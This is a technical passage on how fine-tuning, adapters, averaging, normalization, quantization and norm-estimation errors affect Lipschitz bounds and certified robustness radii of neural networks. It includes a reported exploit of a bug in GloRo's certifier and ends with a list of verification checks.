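A small example compares the LipNeXt update with ordinary gradient descent. Let X be the 2 by 2 identity matrix, let G be the gradient with rows (2, −4) and (0, 0), and let η = 0.1. Ordinary gradient descent gives X − ηG, which has rows (0.8, 0.4) and (0, 1) and a spectral norm of about 1.15. Under the LipNeXt rule, skew(Xᵀ · grad) has rows (0, −2) and (2, 0), so X_new is a rotation and its spectral norm is 1.

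The algebra of an ordinary step shows why it leaves the orthogonal matrices:

(X − ηG)ᵀ(X − ηG) = I − η(XᵀG + GᵀX) + η²GᵀG.

X − ηG is orthogonal only if the last two terms cancel. Replacing G by grad makes the middle term zero, but η²GᵀG remains, so each singular value of the new matrix is √(1 + η²s²), where s is a singular value of grad. A straight step therefore leaves the set of orthogonal matrices even when it starts in an allowed direction. In the example, the spectral norm becomes 1.02. The exponential curves the step so that it stays on the set.

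Adam can move a matrix much further from orthogonality because it rescales the step for each entry separately. Its first step changes each entry by about the learning rate, however small the gradient is. For a 1,024 by 1,024 matrix, one of the widths used in LipNeXt, and a learning rate of 0.001, the first update has a spectral norm between 0.032 and 1.02, depending on the signs of its entries. An orthogonal matrix has a spectral norm of 1, so in the worst case one step roughly doubles it.

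LipNeXt's own training keeps its matrices only approximately orthogonal between resets. To save time, it sums only the first few terms of the series for the matrix exponential exp(A), and fewer when the step is small. The shortest version, I + A + A²/2, lengthens some vectors by a factor of √(1 + θ⁴/4), where θ is the angle of rotation. LipNeXt uses it only when the Frobenius norm of A is below 0.05, so θ is below 0.036 and the error is at most two parts in ten million per step. Over ten thousand such steps, the error could grow to about 0.2 percent per matrix. At the end of each epoch, LipNeXt resets each matrix X to the nearest orthogonal matrix, UVᵀ, where X = UΣVᵀ is the singular value decomposition. Without these resets, the certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 36/255 fell from 73.2 to 72.3 percent. A fine-tuning run that stops in the middle of an epoch needs one last reset.

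Brau and colleagues know of no update rule of this kind that works directly on convolution kernels. LipNeXt, which has no convolutions, shifts some channels by one position in the image and mixes channels with orthogonal matrices.

A saved LipNeXt model therefore consists of plain matrices that happen to be orthogonal. If someone loads it and trains it with ordinary Adam, the matrices stop being orthogonal after the first step, and the forward pass still runs without an error message. Hu and colleagues trained their LipNeXt models from scratch and did not test this case, but it follows from the algebra above. Fine-tuning with their optimizer or placing each matrix under a Φ prevents the problem. Someone who has already trained with Adam can still apply the reset once at the end, which restores L = 1. The further the matrices have drifted, the more the reset changes the function the network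 computes, so the network's accuracy needs to be tested again.

### Free parameters, exported weights and biases

Training the free parameters θ of a parameterized layer W = Φ(θ) keeps the bound, whatever the data and the optimizer. Exporting the network can remove this protection if the file stores only the computed weights W, without θ or Φ. The export doesn't change predictions or certificates, but fine-tuning then trains W directly, which breaks the bound in the same way as Adam does in LipNeXt.

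It is often easy to put the weights back under a parameterization. If W is orthogonal, it can serve as its own parameter matrix for several of the maps. Björck iteration leaves it unchanged, spectral normalization divides it by 1, and AOL's row sums all equal 1. The Cayley transform needs a θ that produces W, which can be computed as

θ = ½ (I − W)(I + W)⁻¹.

This fails if I + W has no inverse. But *Norm-Bounded Low-Rank Adaptation* (Wang, Dvijotham and Manchester, 2025) proves that, for any square matrix W, I + W can always be made invertible by flipping the signs of some rows of W. A fixed sign flip after the layer undoes the change. For an exported AOL layer that is not orthogonal, Φ(W) meets the norm limit but differs from W, so the network's outputs change before fine-tuning begins.

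Training only the biases keeps the bound for every kind of Lipschitz network, including one with exported weights, because biases don't affect the Lipschitz constant. *Fast Trainable Projection for Robust Fine-Tuning* (Tian, Smith and colleagues, 2023) compared methods for adapting a pre-trained image model to label every pixel of an image. Training only biases scored 70.3 on clean images, while full fine-tuning scored 66.0. That model had no Lipschitz constraint, so the result shows only that training biases alone can adapt a model usefully.

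### A new last layer

Suppose the rest of the network has a bound of K and produces features h(x), and a new last layer computes the score of class i as w_i · h(x) + b_i. A perturbation δ changes the features by at most K · ‖δ‖, so it changes the lead of class j over class i by at most ‖w_j − w_i‖ · K · ‖δ‖. This is the quantity K_ji from GloRo. The certified radius for a predicted class j is therefore the smallest value of

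(F_j(x) − F_i(x)) / (‖w_j − w_i‖ · K)

over all other classes i.

If the new layer's matrix has a spectral norm of at most 1, then ‖w_j − w_i‖ is at most √2, the usual factor in the certificate theorem, because w_j − w_i is the transposed matrix times a vector of length √2. If the rows are only known to have length 1, two of them can point in opposite directions, and the distance between them is then 2. With K = 1 and a margin of 0.8, the radius is 0.57 under the spectral norm limit, but can be as small as 0.40 when only the row lengths are fixed. Classifiers are often built by scaling each row to length 1, which is easy to mistake for limiting the spectral norm. Software that assumed √2 for such a classifier would report radii up to 41 percent too large.

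A user can freeze a 1-Lipschitz body, train any linear layer on top and still get a valid certificate. This includes an ordinary linear probe, whose weights need no constraint because larger weights raise both the leads and the distances ‖w_j − w_i‖ in the formula. With 1,000 classes, there are 499,500 pairs of rows, but their distances need calculating only once. If the new head has several layers, the product K also includes the spectral norms of the additional layers.

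### Normalization statistics

Fine-tuning can also raise the bound by changing batch normalization's stored statistics, which the optimizer doesn't update. At prediction time, batch normalization divides each channel by a stored standard deviation and multiplies it by a trained scale, so its Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio of scale to standard deviation among the channels. Whenever the layer is in training mode, the software updates the stored standard deviations with a running average over the batches, even if the user has frozen all the weights. Training a linear probe can therefore change the bound of a supposedly frozen body.

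For example, if the scale is 1 and the smallest standard deviation in a layer falls from 0.5 to 0.4 on the new images, the layer's Lipschitz constant rises from 2 to 2.5. If this happens in ten layers, the network's bound grows by a factor of 1.25¹⁰ ≈ 9.3, and certificates that use the old bound are 9.3 times too large. If the new images have a larger spread, the constant falls, and the old certificates are still valid but smaller than they could be.

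Keeping these layers in evaluation mode freezes the statistics. Otherwise, the ratios must be recomputed after fine-tuning. A layer that subtracts the stored mean and leaves the scale alone avoids the problem, because a constant shift doesn't change distances. Networks built for certification often omit normalization altogether, as in DEEL's tutorial for the Orthogonium library, *Training a 1-Lipschitz constrained network on CIFAR10 with Orthogonium*. Layer normalization, common in transformers, is worse for certificates. It divides by the spread of the current input, so its gain has no upper limit as that spread approaches zero, and its statistics can't be stored.

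### Scaling and resizing the input

Most image classifiers first subtract the average pixel value of the training set and divide by the standard deviation s, which multiplies every perturbation by 1/s. A 1-Lipschitz network after this step has a bound of L = 1/s in units of the original pixels. If the colour channels have different standard deviations, L is 1 divided by the smallest one. In the DEEL tutorial, the smallest is about 0.193, so the code certifies with L ≈ 5.2 even though every layer of the network is 1-Lipschitz.

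Fine-tuning scripts often recompute the normalization statistics for the new dataset. Suppose the old images had a standard deviation of 0.25 and the new ones, perhaps low-contrast medical scans, have 0.10. Dividing by the new value raises L from 4 to 10. An image with a margin of 0.8 previously had a certified radius of 0.141, just enough for the smallest usual budget of 36/255. The same margin now certifies a radius of only 0.057, but certification code that still uses the old L will incorrectly report 0.141.

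Keeping the old scaling would leave L at 4, but the new images would then differ less from one another at the network's input than with stronger scaling, and a 1-Lipschitz network can separate them by only as much as they differ. Stronger scaling can increase the margins by at most the factor by which it increases L. The choice may affect how well training works, but the certificate is valid with either scaling if it uses the matching L.

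Resizing has the same effect. To feed 32 by 32 images to a network built for 224 by 224 images, a user might repeat each pixel seven times in both directions. Every changed pixel then appears 49 times, so the length of a perturbation grows by a factor of √49 = 7, and so does the Lipschitz bound measured on the original image.

### Averaging fine-tuned copies

Engineers sometimes average the weights of several models, or of one model before and after fine-tuning. Tian and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP, a model pre-trained on captioned images, and tested it on four altered versions of the ImageNet test, including sketches and artistic renderings. Its average accuracy was 47.0 percent after ordinary fine-tuning and 55.6 percent when they interpolated between the fine-tuned and original weights.

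Averaging keeps a norm limit of 1. For any two matrices A and B with spectral norms of at most 1, the triangle inequality gives

‖½A + ½B‖ ≤ ½‖A‖ + ½‖B‖ ≤ 1.

The same reasoning covers unequal weights, as long as they are positive and sum to 1. *CRMA* (Nayudu, Nutakki et al., 2026) uses the same inequality to prove a norm limit for a matrix inside its adapter. The method alternately rescales the rows and columns of a trained matrix until each sums to 1. The resulting matrix has no negative entries, so by Birkhoff's theorem it is a weighted average of permutation matrices. Each permutation matrix has a spectral norm of 1, so the average has a norm of at most 1.

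Averaging the weight matrices does destroy orthogonality. The two rotations in the Cayley example, by about 53 and 84 degrees, average to a rotation by the angle halfway between them, multiplied by the cosine of half their difference, or about 0.96. If each of 20 layers shrinks its input by this factor, the signal falls to less than half its length. The certificate with L = 1 is still correct, but margins would shrink by a similar factor. Averaging the free parameters and then applying Φ avoids this loss. In the example, a = 0.5 and a = 0.9 average to 0.7, which gives a rotation by about 70 degrees with no shrinkage.

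LipNeXt has no free parameters to average. Hu and colleagues found that averaging the matrices and then repeating the decomposition every few steps was too slow, so their optimizer records the skew-symmetric exponents of the recent steps, returns to the matrix from before those steps, and applies half the sum of the exponents in a single exponential. The result approximates the average and stays orthogonal up to truncation error.

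For networks that control the bound through the loss, averaging the weights of two copies may not preserve the bound, so it has to be computed again for the averaged network. Suppose each copy has two layers, with spectral norms of 2 and 0.5 in one copy and 0.5 and 2 in the other. Both copies then have a bound of 1. If the corresponding layers stretch the same directions, each averaged layer has a norm of 1.25, and the bound rises to about 1.56.

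### What an adapter does to the bound

When a low-rank adapter adds BA to an orthogonal matrix W, the triangle inequality limits the layer's norm only to

‖W + BA‖ ≤ 1 + ‖BA‖.

Tian and colleagues prove that if a network has a Lipschitz bound of L₀ and fine-tuning adds a function with a bound of L_d, the new network has a bound of L₀ + L_d. When fine-tuning changes every layer, the network's bound is the product of these per-layer sums. An orthogonal layer has a bound of 1, so adding an adapter whose product BA has a spectral norm of 0.1 to each of 20 such layers can raise the network's bound to 1.1²⁰ ≈ 6.7. At a margin of 1, the certified radius then falls from 0.707 to 0.105.

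The calculation assumes the worst case, in which the adapter's output points in the same direction as W's output. If the adapter instead has rank 1 and its output is perpendicular to W's output for the same vector, the layer's norm is about 1.051, and 20 such layers give a bound of about 2.7 and a radius of 0.26. So measuring the norm of W + BA can give a much better certificate than adding the norms of W and BA.

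An adapter BA cannot improve the bound of an orthogonal layer W if the rank of BA is smaller than the number of inputs. BA then sends some nonzero vectors to zero, and on those vectors the adapted layer acts exactly like W and preserves length. The adapter can therefore only leave the layer's spectral norm at 1 or raise it.

The bound depends on where a change is added as much as on how large the change is. If the same small change were added once, at the output of the network, the lemma of Tian and colleagues would give a bound of 1.1 instead of 6.7. An adapter could also sit inside the parameterization, so that the layer computes Φ(θ + BA) and the optimizer trains only B and A. Since θ + BA is a real matrix, the layer meets its norm limit for every B and A. The number of trainable parameters stays small, but the software has to evaluate Φ in every training step.

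Limiting an adapter's norm does not limit the norm of the layer around it. For example, CRMA's adapter for language models contains a matrix whose spectral norm is always at most 1, and in 867 logged training steps the measured norm differed from 1 by at most about one part in ten million. Nayudu and colleagues state that this limit does not extend to the whole transformer block, because the base model and the accompanying LoRA adapters are unconstrained. Their company withholds parts of the method, so outsiders cannot fully reproduce the work.

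### Multiplying by an orthogonal matrix

An adapter can also multiply the weight matrix W. Orthogonal fine-tuning, which Qiu and colleagues introduced in 2023 for text-to-image models, freezes W and trains an orthogonal matrix R, and the layer uses RW. Multiplying by R doesn't change the singular values of W, so a layer with a spectral norm of at most 1 keeps that bound, and an orthogonal layer stays orthogonal. R comes from a parameterization such as the Cayley transform, so the argument for parameterized layers applies to it too. ETHER, a later method by Bini and colleagues, uses reflections, which are also orthogonal.

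A reflection shows why the size of an update is a poor guide to its effect on the bound. For a vector u of length 1, the matrix R = I − 2uuᵀ reflects every input in the plane perpendicular to u. It changes an orthogonal W to

RW = W − 2u(uᵀW).

This is a rank-1 update with a spectral norm of 2, twenty times that of the adapter in the example above. The triangle inequality gives an upper bound of 3 on the layer's norm, but the norm is exactly 1 because the update is matched to W.

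For a square orthogonal layer, the method can in principle reach any other orthogonal matrix Q by choosing R = QWᵀ, so it restricts the layer no more than the original constraint did. A full R has about half as many free parameters as W has entries, so practical versions use simpler matrices and reach fewer targets. For layers with singular values below 1, such as AOL's, the method can rotate the outputs but cannot change those singular values. Some variants also train a scale factor for each output. This can multiply the layer's norm by as much as the largest factor, so L must include that factor.

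The idea extends to convolutional networks, because an orthogonal matrix that mixes the channels at each position of the image is an orthogonal layer. Inserting one after a frozen 1-Lipschitz convolution adds trainable parameters without changing the network's bound.

### Norm-bounded adapters

Wang and colleagues developed NB-LoRA, a low-rank adapter whose singular values cannot exceed limits that the user sets in advance. The update to the weight matrix has the form

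U = 2BᵀSA, with AAᵀ + BBᵀ = I,

where S is a diagonal matrix with the limits s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ … ≥ s_r on its diagonal. A rectangular Cayley transform produces A and B from free parameters. To see that the limits hold, write the update as 2QᵀK with Q = S^(½)B and K = S^(½)A. A matrix version of the inequality 2ab ≤ a² + b² states that the j-th singular value of 2QᵀK is at most that of QQᵀ + KKᵀ. That sum equals S^(½)(BBᵀ + AAᵀ)S^(½) = S, so the j-th singular value of U is at most s_j. Wang and colleagues also prove that every matrix of the permitted rank that respects these limits can be written in this form. With S = I, it is the linear version of the sandwich layer of Wang and Manchester.

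NB-LoRA's construction also solves a training problem unrelated to robustness. Ordinary LoRA starts with one of its two matrices at zero and the other small, so the first gradients are tiny, and users raise the learning rate to compensate. In NB-LoRA, B also starts at zero, but the condition AAᵀ + BBᵀ = I then forces A to be large, so the first gradients are large enough to be useful. The norm limit also keeps training stable at high learning rates.

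Wang and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning the language model LLaMA-3-70B to solve mathematical word problems. The table gives the percentage of problems solved at three learning rates. PiSSA is a variant of LoRA that takes its starting values from the largest singular values of the pre-trained weights.

| Method | 0.00005 | 0.0001 | 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 86.2 | 86.2 | training failed |
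| PiSSA | 83.6 | 79.0 | 41.8 |
| NB-LoRA | 87.1 | 85.4 | 83.3 |

NB-LoRA needed about 5 percent more memory and 9 percent more training time than LoRA. On the smaller LLaMA-2-7B with rank-128 adapters, NB-LoRA with a spectral norm limit reached accuracies of 57.7, 60.5 and 60.0 percent at three learning rates from 0.0001 to 0.001. LoRA reached 52.8 and 58.3 percent at the two lower rates and failed at the highest. With rank 16, the advantage was smaller, and LoRA did slightly better than the spectral-norm version at the two higher rates.

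Wang and colleagues also tested how much a vision transformer trained to classify ImageNet photographs forgets when it then learns to read house numbers. With LoRA and two related methods, its ImageNet accuracy fell from around 80 percent to below 10 percent. NB-LoRA kept most of the original accuracy and learned the new task about as well. They limited the nuclear norm of the update, which is the sum of its singular values, to a fraction of the pre-trained matrix's nuclear norm, and tried fractions from 0.1 to 1.6. At 0.1, the NB-LoRA updates stayed within the limit, while those of several other methods were more than ten times larger.

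None of these experiments measured adversarial or certified robustness. The models were transformers with ordinary attention layers, which have no finite Lipschitz constant, so the theorem could not have certified them whatever adapter was used. The results show that norm limits can stabilize training and reduce forgetting, but the settings that worked well for those purposes would not keep a certificate.

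In the language-model tests, the default limit on the spectral norm of the update was 1. An orthogonal layer with such an update can reach a spectral norm of 2, so 20 of these layers in sequence can have a Lipschitz bound of 2²⁰, about a million. Limiting the nuclear norm is even less suitable. An orthogonal matrix of size 768 has a nuclear norm of 768, so a limit of 0.1 times that norm allows updates with a nuclear norm of 76.8, nearly all of which could fall on a single singular value.

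To use NB-LoRA with a certified network, a user would have to choose the limit from the certificate. With 20 orthogonal layers and a spectral limit of δ on each update, the final bound is at most (1 + δ)²⁰, so keeping it to at most 2 requires a δ no larger than about 0.035. Unlike ordinary LoRA, NB-LoRA allows this calculation before training begins. But it bounds only the update, so the certificate still requires a known norm for the frozen matrix W and for every other part of the network. Each radius also has to be recomputed with the larger L. Wang and colleagues did not address whether an update that small can learn a new task.

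Tian and colleagues limit the size of the change in another way. After each training step, their optimizer pulls the weights back to within a certain distance of the pre-trained ones, learned separately for each layer. They tested robustness to changes in image style, not to attacks, by fine-tuning an image model on photographs and evaluating it on sketches, paintings, infographics and clip art. Average accuracy was 37.6 percent, compared with 34.5 percent for ordinary fine-tuning. Their theory measures distance by the largest change in any single input or output value. For a layer with 1,024 outputs, the corresponding limit under Euclidean distance can be √1024 = 32 times weaker.

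### The procedures compared

In the table, "kept" means that the old L still holds without recalculation. "Measurable" means that L may rise but the method gives a direct way to compute the new value. "Lost" means that the old L may be wrong and the procedure neither limits nor recomputes it. In that case a user can still multiply the layers' new spectral norms, but the product may be too large to certify anything useful. The rows on new layers, statistics and adapters assume that the rest of the network stays frozen.

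| Procedure | Constraint in the forward pass | Constraint in the loss | Constraint in the optimizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further training with the original loss and optimizer | kept | measurable | kept |
| Further training with an ordinary loss and Adam | kept with Φ in place, lost for exported weights | measurable for GloRo, lost for Parseval penalties | lost |
| Training only the biases | kept | kept | kept |
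| New last layer with spectral norm at most 1 | kept | measurable | kept |
| New last layer without a constraint | measurable | measurable | measurable |
| New batch normalization statistics | measurable | measurable | measurable |
| New input scaling or image size | measurable | measurable | measurable |
| Averaging two fine-tuned copies | kept, but orthogonality only if the free parameters are averaged | measurable | kept, but not orthogonality |
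| Low-rank adapter added to the weights | measurable | measurable | measurable |
| Low-rank adapter inside Φ | kept | does not apply | does not apply |
| Multiplication by an orthogonal matrix | kept | kept | kept |
| NB-LoRA with a spectral limit | measurable, with a ceiling known in advance | measurable, with a ceiling known in advance | measurable, with a ceiling known in advance |

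## Can the computed bound be wrong after fine-tuning?

The certificate theorem assumes exact arithmetic and exactly computed layers, but its implementation estimates spectral norms in a limited number of steps, truncates infinite series and rounds every result. The software can therefore report certified radii that are too large even when the network's bound holds in exact arithmetic. Fine-tuning raises this risk because settings that were accurate enough for the original weights may not be accurate enough for the new ones.

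Certificates are invalid only if the computed L is too low, since an L that is too high makes the radii smaller. Similarly, *Depthwise Separable Convolutions Allow for Fast and Memory-Efficient Spectral Normalization* (2021) notes that dividing a kernel by an overestimate of its norm still leaves the layer 1-Lipschitz. Small errors in the layer norms multiply with depth. If each of 20 layers has a norm of 1.02 and the software uses 1, the reported radii can be 49 percent too large.

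### Power iteration

The power method, also called power iteration, estimates the spectral norm of a matrix M. It starts from a vector v of length 1 and repeats

v ← MᵀMv / ‖MᵀMv‖.

Power iteration estimates the spectral norm of M as ‖Mv‖, where v has length 1. The spectral norm is the largest value ‖Mv‖ can take for any such v, so the estimate never exceeds it. Each step multiplies the part of v along each singular direction by the square of that direction's singular value. The most stretched direction eventually dominates, but this takes many steps if the two largest singular values are close.

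Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration*, measured the error on 100 random matrices with 2,000 rows and 1,000 columns. The estimates were 3.3 percent too low on average after 10 steps and 0.14 percent too low after 100. Estimates 3.3 percent too low in each of 20 layers would make the reported radii almost twice as large as they should be.

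To save time, training software often runs only one step per update and starts it from the vector v that it stored at the previous update. This works while the weights change slowly, since v then stays close to the most stretched direction. A large update can leave v stale. Suppose a layer's matrix is diagonal with entries 1 and 0.5, and the stored vector points along (1, 0.01), close to the correct direction. One large fine-tuning step, or merging an adapter into the weights, then changes the entries to 1 and 2. The spectral norm is now 2, but power iteration takes several steps to find it:

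| Steps after the change | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated norm | 1.002 | 1.04 | 1.37 | 1.90 | 1.99 |

If the software divides the matrix by the first estimate, the layer has a norm of almost 2 instead of 1. For an image with a margin of 0.8, the software then reports a radius of 0.57, but the theorem supports only 0.28. If the stored vector had been exactly (1, 0), the estimate would have stayed at 1 no matter how many steps followed.

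With orthogonal layers, the error from running too few steps of power iteration can stay hidden until someone fine-tunes them. An orthogonal matrix preserves every length, so power iteration gives the correct norm of 1 from any starting vector in a single step. Suppose an adapter raises one singular value of a 1,024 by 1,024 orthogonal matrix to 1.1 and leaves the others at 1. A random starting vector typically has only about 1/1,024 of its squared length in the affected direction, and each step increases that share by a factor of at most 1.46. The estimated norm is about 1.0007 after 5 steps, 1.004 after 10 and 1.099 after 30. With 20 such layers, the five-step estimates multiply to 1.01, while the true norms multiply to 6.7. At a margin of 1, the software would report a radius of 0.70 instead of 0.105.

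Researchers still use five steps. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) rescales convolution kernels by a five-step estimate and treats the result as having a norm of at most 1. The exact calculation that the paper offers as an alternative guarantees this bound, but the estimate does not.

### Gram iteration

Gram iteration approaches the spectral norm from above. It starts from M₀ = M and repeats M_{i+1} = M_iᵀM_i. After n iterations, the bound is

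‖M‖ ≤ (‖M_n‖_F)^(1/2ⁿ).

The bound is valid because each iteration replaces M with MᵀM, which squares the spectral norm, and the Frobenius norm of a matrix is never smaller than its spectral norm. After n iterations the spectral norm has been raised to the power 2ⁿ, and the root undoes this. For the diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 2, the bounds after 0, 1 and 2 iterations are 2.24, 2.03 and 2.001. For the matrix with one singular value of 1.1, five iterations give 1.12 and six give 1.1000. Stopping early makes the certificates smaller, but they remain valid.

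Gram iteration is also fast. On the random matrices, Delattre and colleagues got within 7 parts per million of the true norm after 10 Gram iterations, which took 1.8 milliseconds. A hundred steps of power iteration took 10.3 milliseconds and were still 0.14 percent too low. However, Gram iteration has to store and multiply whole matrices, while power iteration only multiplies matrices by vectors.

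The entries of M_i can grow very fast, so the software has to rescale the matrix in every iteration and undo the rescaling at the end. If it doesn't undo the rescaling, the result is no longer a bound.

Gram iteration can also measure the norms for a penalty during training. Delattre and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10 and penalized every convolution whose measured norm exceeded 1. The norms ended at 1 with Gram iteration, while some reached 1.1 with an older power iteration method. The researchers also fine-tuned an ordinary pre-trained ResNet-18 with their penalty for ten epochs. Its ImageNet accuracy was 70.5 percent, compared with 69.8 percent for the ordinary model. They did not measure certified accuracy.

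### The norm of a kernel is not the norm of its convolution

Spectral normalization, as Miyato and colleagues published it in 2018, reshapes a convolution's kernel into a matrix R, with one row per output channel and one column for each pair of input channel and kernel position, and divides the kernel by the spectral norm of R. That norm is not the spectral norm of the convolution, and Delattre and colleagues call it a loose proxy. The two are easily confused, and Brau and colleagues describe the method as normalizing the convolution itself.

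The correction factor follows from how a convolution works. At each position p, the layer computes R · x_p, where x_p contains the input values that the kernel covers. With a kernel of height h and width w that moves one pixel at a time, each input value appears in at most h · w of these patches, so

‖output‖² = Σ_p ‖R · x_p‖² ≤ ‖R‖² · Σ_p ‖x_p‖² ≤ ‖R‖² · h · w · ‖x‖².

The convolution's norm is therefore at most √(hw) · ‖R‖, or 3 · ‖R‖ for a 3 by 3 kernel. A 3 by 3 kernel with every entry equal to 1/3 reaches this limit, since it has ‖R‖ = 1 and multiplies a constant image by 9 · 1/3 = 3. In a network of 20 such layers, using a bound of 1 for each layer could understate the network's Lipschitz constant by a factor of 3²⁰, about 3.5 billion.

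Dividing every kernel by the extra factor of 3 restores a valid bound, but it can waste most of the margin. A kernel with a single entry of 1 copies the image and already has a norm of 1, and the division would reduce it to 1/3. *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks* warns that this kind of bound pushes the network towards low Lipschitz constants and limits what it can learn. Measuring the norm of the convolution itself is better. *Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization* (2018) notes that this norm depends on the stride and the padding, and accounts for both by running power iteration through the convolution and its transpose. The resulting estimate can still be below the true norm.

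Padding also affects Gram iteration. Delattre and colleagues apply it frequency by frequency, which assumes that the convolution wraps around the edges of the image, but most networks pad the edges with zeros. In one layer of a ResNet-18, the wrap-around bound was 4.39, just below the zero-padded norm of 4.41. A slightly larger frequency grid fixes this, because a zero-padded convolution is part of a wrap-around convolution on a larger image, and a matrix's norm is never smaller than that of any part of it. *Tight and Efficient Upper Bound on Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers* (2024) also uses this fact about norms. For 3 by 3 kernels on 32 by 32 images, a 34 by 34 grid is large enough.

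### Truncated series and drift

Singla and Feizi's error limit implies that an SOC layer computed with k terms of the series has norm at most 1 + ‖A‖ᵏ/k!, where A is the skew-symmetric convolution. If ‖A‖ is 1, the norm exceeds 1 by at most 0.0014 with 6 terms and about two parts in a billion with 12. This limit grows quickly with ‖A‖. If fine-tuning makes A larger and a poor norm estimate leaves ‖A‖ at 3 after rescaling, the limit on the excess rises to 1.0 with 6 terms and 0.001 with 12.

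Björck iteration is much safer. A single pass turns every matrix with a norm of at most 2 into one with a norm of at most 1, so stopping early reduces the margin but leaves the bound valid. A pass also corrects the error from the stale estimate in the example above, where the norm after division was just under 2. The passes diverge if the starting norm is above √5, or about 2.24.

In LipNeXt, each matrix can drift from orthogonality by about 0.2 percent over ten thousand steps between resets, and this error also multiplies with depth. A network with 32 blocks and three such matrices per block has a worst-case factor of 1.002⁹⁶ ≈ 1.21, a total error of 21 percent. Hu and colleagues do not report how far from orthogonal their matrices were when they certified, but a final reset in high precision reduces this error to the rounding level.

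### Low precision and quantization

Many models are trained in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that keeps only about two or three significant decimal digits. Hu and colleagues trained LipNeXt in this format, but they trained LiResNet, which relies on power iteration, in 32-bit precision because it occasionally produced numbers too large for bfloat16 on ImageNet.

Rounding can also undo a reset. Storing an orthogonal matrix in bfloat16 changes each entry by up to 0.4 percent. For a matrix of width 1,024, the worst-case norm after rounding is 1.125, but the norm is closer to 1.002 if the rounding errors behave like random noise.

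Engineers often quantize a model after fine-tuning, rounding its weights to a small set of values to make it run faster. By a rough calculation, 8-bit rounding raises the norm of a 1,024 by 1,024 orthogonal matrix with noise-like entries from 1 to about 1.016. Over 20 layers this multiplies to about 1.37, so certificates that still use L = 1 could be 37 percent too large. Recomputing L from the measured norms of the quantized weights corrects this.

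Rounding the layers' outputs turns the network into a step function, which has no finite Lipschitz constant, so the theorem applies to the exact network and not to the program that runs. If every computed score is within η of its exact value, each lead can be off by 2η at the original image and by another 2η at the perturbed one, so subtracting 4η from the margin accounts for both. With a margin of 0.8, L = 1 and η = 0.01, the radius falls from 0.57 to 0.54. The harder step is proving a value of η for the whole network.

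### A formally verified certifier

The code that computes the bound can also be wrong. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found three flaws in the reference code for GloRo, a training method that measures and penalizes a network's bound.

One flaw was in the power iteration, where the code added 10⁻⁹ to the vector's length to avoid dividing by zero when normalizing. With very small weights, the vector's length can be well below 10⁻⁹, so the vector shrinks at every step and the estimate is too low. For a layer with a single weight of 10⁻⁵, the code returned 9.43 · 10⁻⁶.

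Tobler and colleagues showed how to exploit that seemingly harmless error. They trained an ordinary classifier on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, to 98.45 percent accuracy. Then they repeatedly halved the weights of the second-to-last layer and doubled those of the last. This hardly changed the network's predictions or its true Lipschitz constant but made the computed bound tiny. The code reported that 98.42 percent of the 10,000 test images were correctly classified and certified at ε = 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within that distance for 8,682 of the certified images.

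This flaw matters to anyone who fine-tunes a downloaded model, because an attacker can plant it in the starting weights. Tobler and colleagues report that the false certificates can persist even after robust training from those weights.

The second flaw was that the code ignored every class tied for the top score when comparing that score with its rivals. If all scores were equal, no rivals remained, so the code certified the input at any radius, even though an input with tied scores lies exactly on a decision boundary. A gradient search found such inputs for models trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST. The third flaw was that rounding made the computed Lipschitz bound 0 when weights were about 10⁻³⁸, so the code certified every input.

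Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language whose compiler checks mathematical proofs about the code. The replacement uses exact fractions instead of rounded numbers and Gram iteration instead of power iteration. It cuts the fractions to 16 decimal places to keep them manageable, and it increases the bound by a proven limit on the resulting error.

For networks trained normally with GloRo, the verified program had almost the same certified accuracy as the original code. On an MNIST network with eight hidden layers, it certified 95.74 percent of the test images at ε = 0.3, compared with 95.76 percent for the original. The program has to recompute the bounds whenever the weights change, which took 17 minutes for this network and 19 hours for a CIFAR-10 network. After that, certifying each prediction takes about 8 milliseconds.

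The program handles only fully connected ReLU networks without biases, so it cannot certify any of the convolutional networks described earlier. Its proof also assumes exact real arithmetic, so it does not cover the rounding error η.

### Checks before using the certificates

A fine-tuned model needs the following checks before anyone relies on its radii:

1. Finish every change to the weights first, including merged adapters, averaging, orthogonal resets and quantization. Then compute L from the numbers that will actually run, with the current normalization statistics and input scaling.
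2. Bound each layer's norm from above, by Gram iteration or a full singular value decomposition in 64-bit arithmetic. For a convolution, use the padding, stride and image size of the deployed network.
3. Run power iteration from several new random vectors. If any result is clearly above the upper bound, the code has a bug.
4. For SOC layers, measure ‖A‖ again and choose the number of terms to match. For Björck layers, use about 15 passes and retest the accuracy, since the extra passes change the weights.
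5. Give the certifier cases with known answers, such as tied scores, which it must reject, and layers with very small weights, whose norms it must not underestimate.
6. Attack certified images within their certified radii. One success shows that something in the calculation is wrong.
7. Subtract an allowance for rounding from each margin before dividing by √2 · L.

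## Does certified accuracy survive a change of data and loss?

Fine-tuning can remove most of a network's certified accuracy even when its Lipschitz bound stays at exactly 1. When the bound is fixed, the certified radius depends only on the margin, and no parameterization sets a lower limit on margins. Margins depend mainly on the new images and the loss function.

### Margin thresholds

By the certificate theorem, a 1-Lipschitz network certifies a correct answer at radius ε when the margin is at least √2 · ε. The required margin is 0.20 for ε = 36/255, 0.40 for 72/255, 0.60 for 108/255 and 1.41 for ε = 1, a radius common in work on randomized smoothing. A network with Lipschitz bound L needs L times these margins.

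Suppose a 1-Lipschitz network classifies the same five test images before and after fine-tuning, with these margins measured from the true class:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Image 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin before | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.25 | −0.10 |
| Margin after | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.08 |

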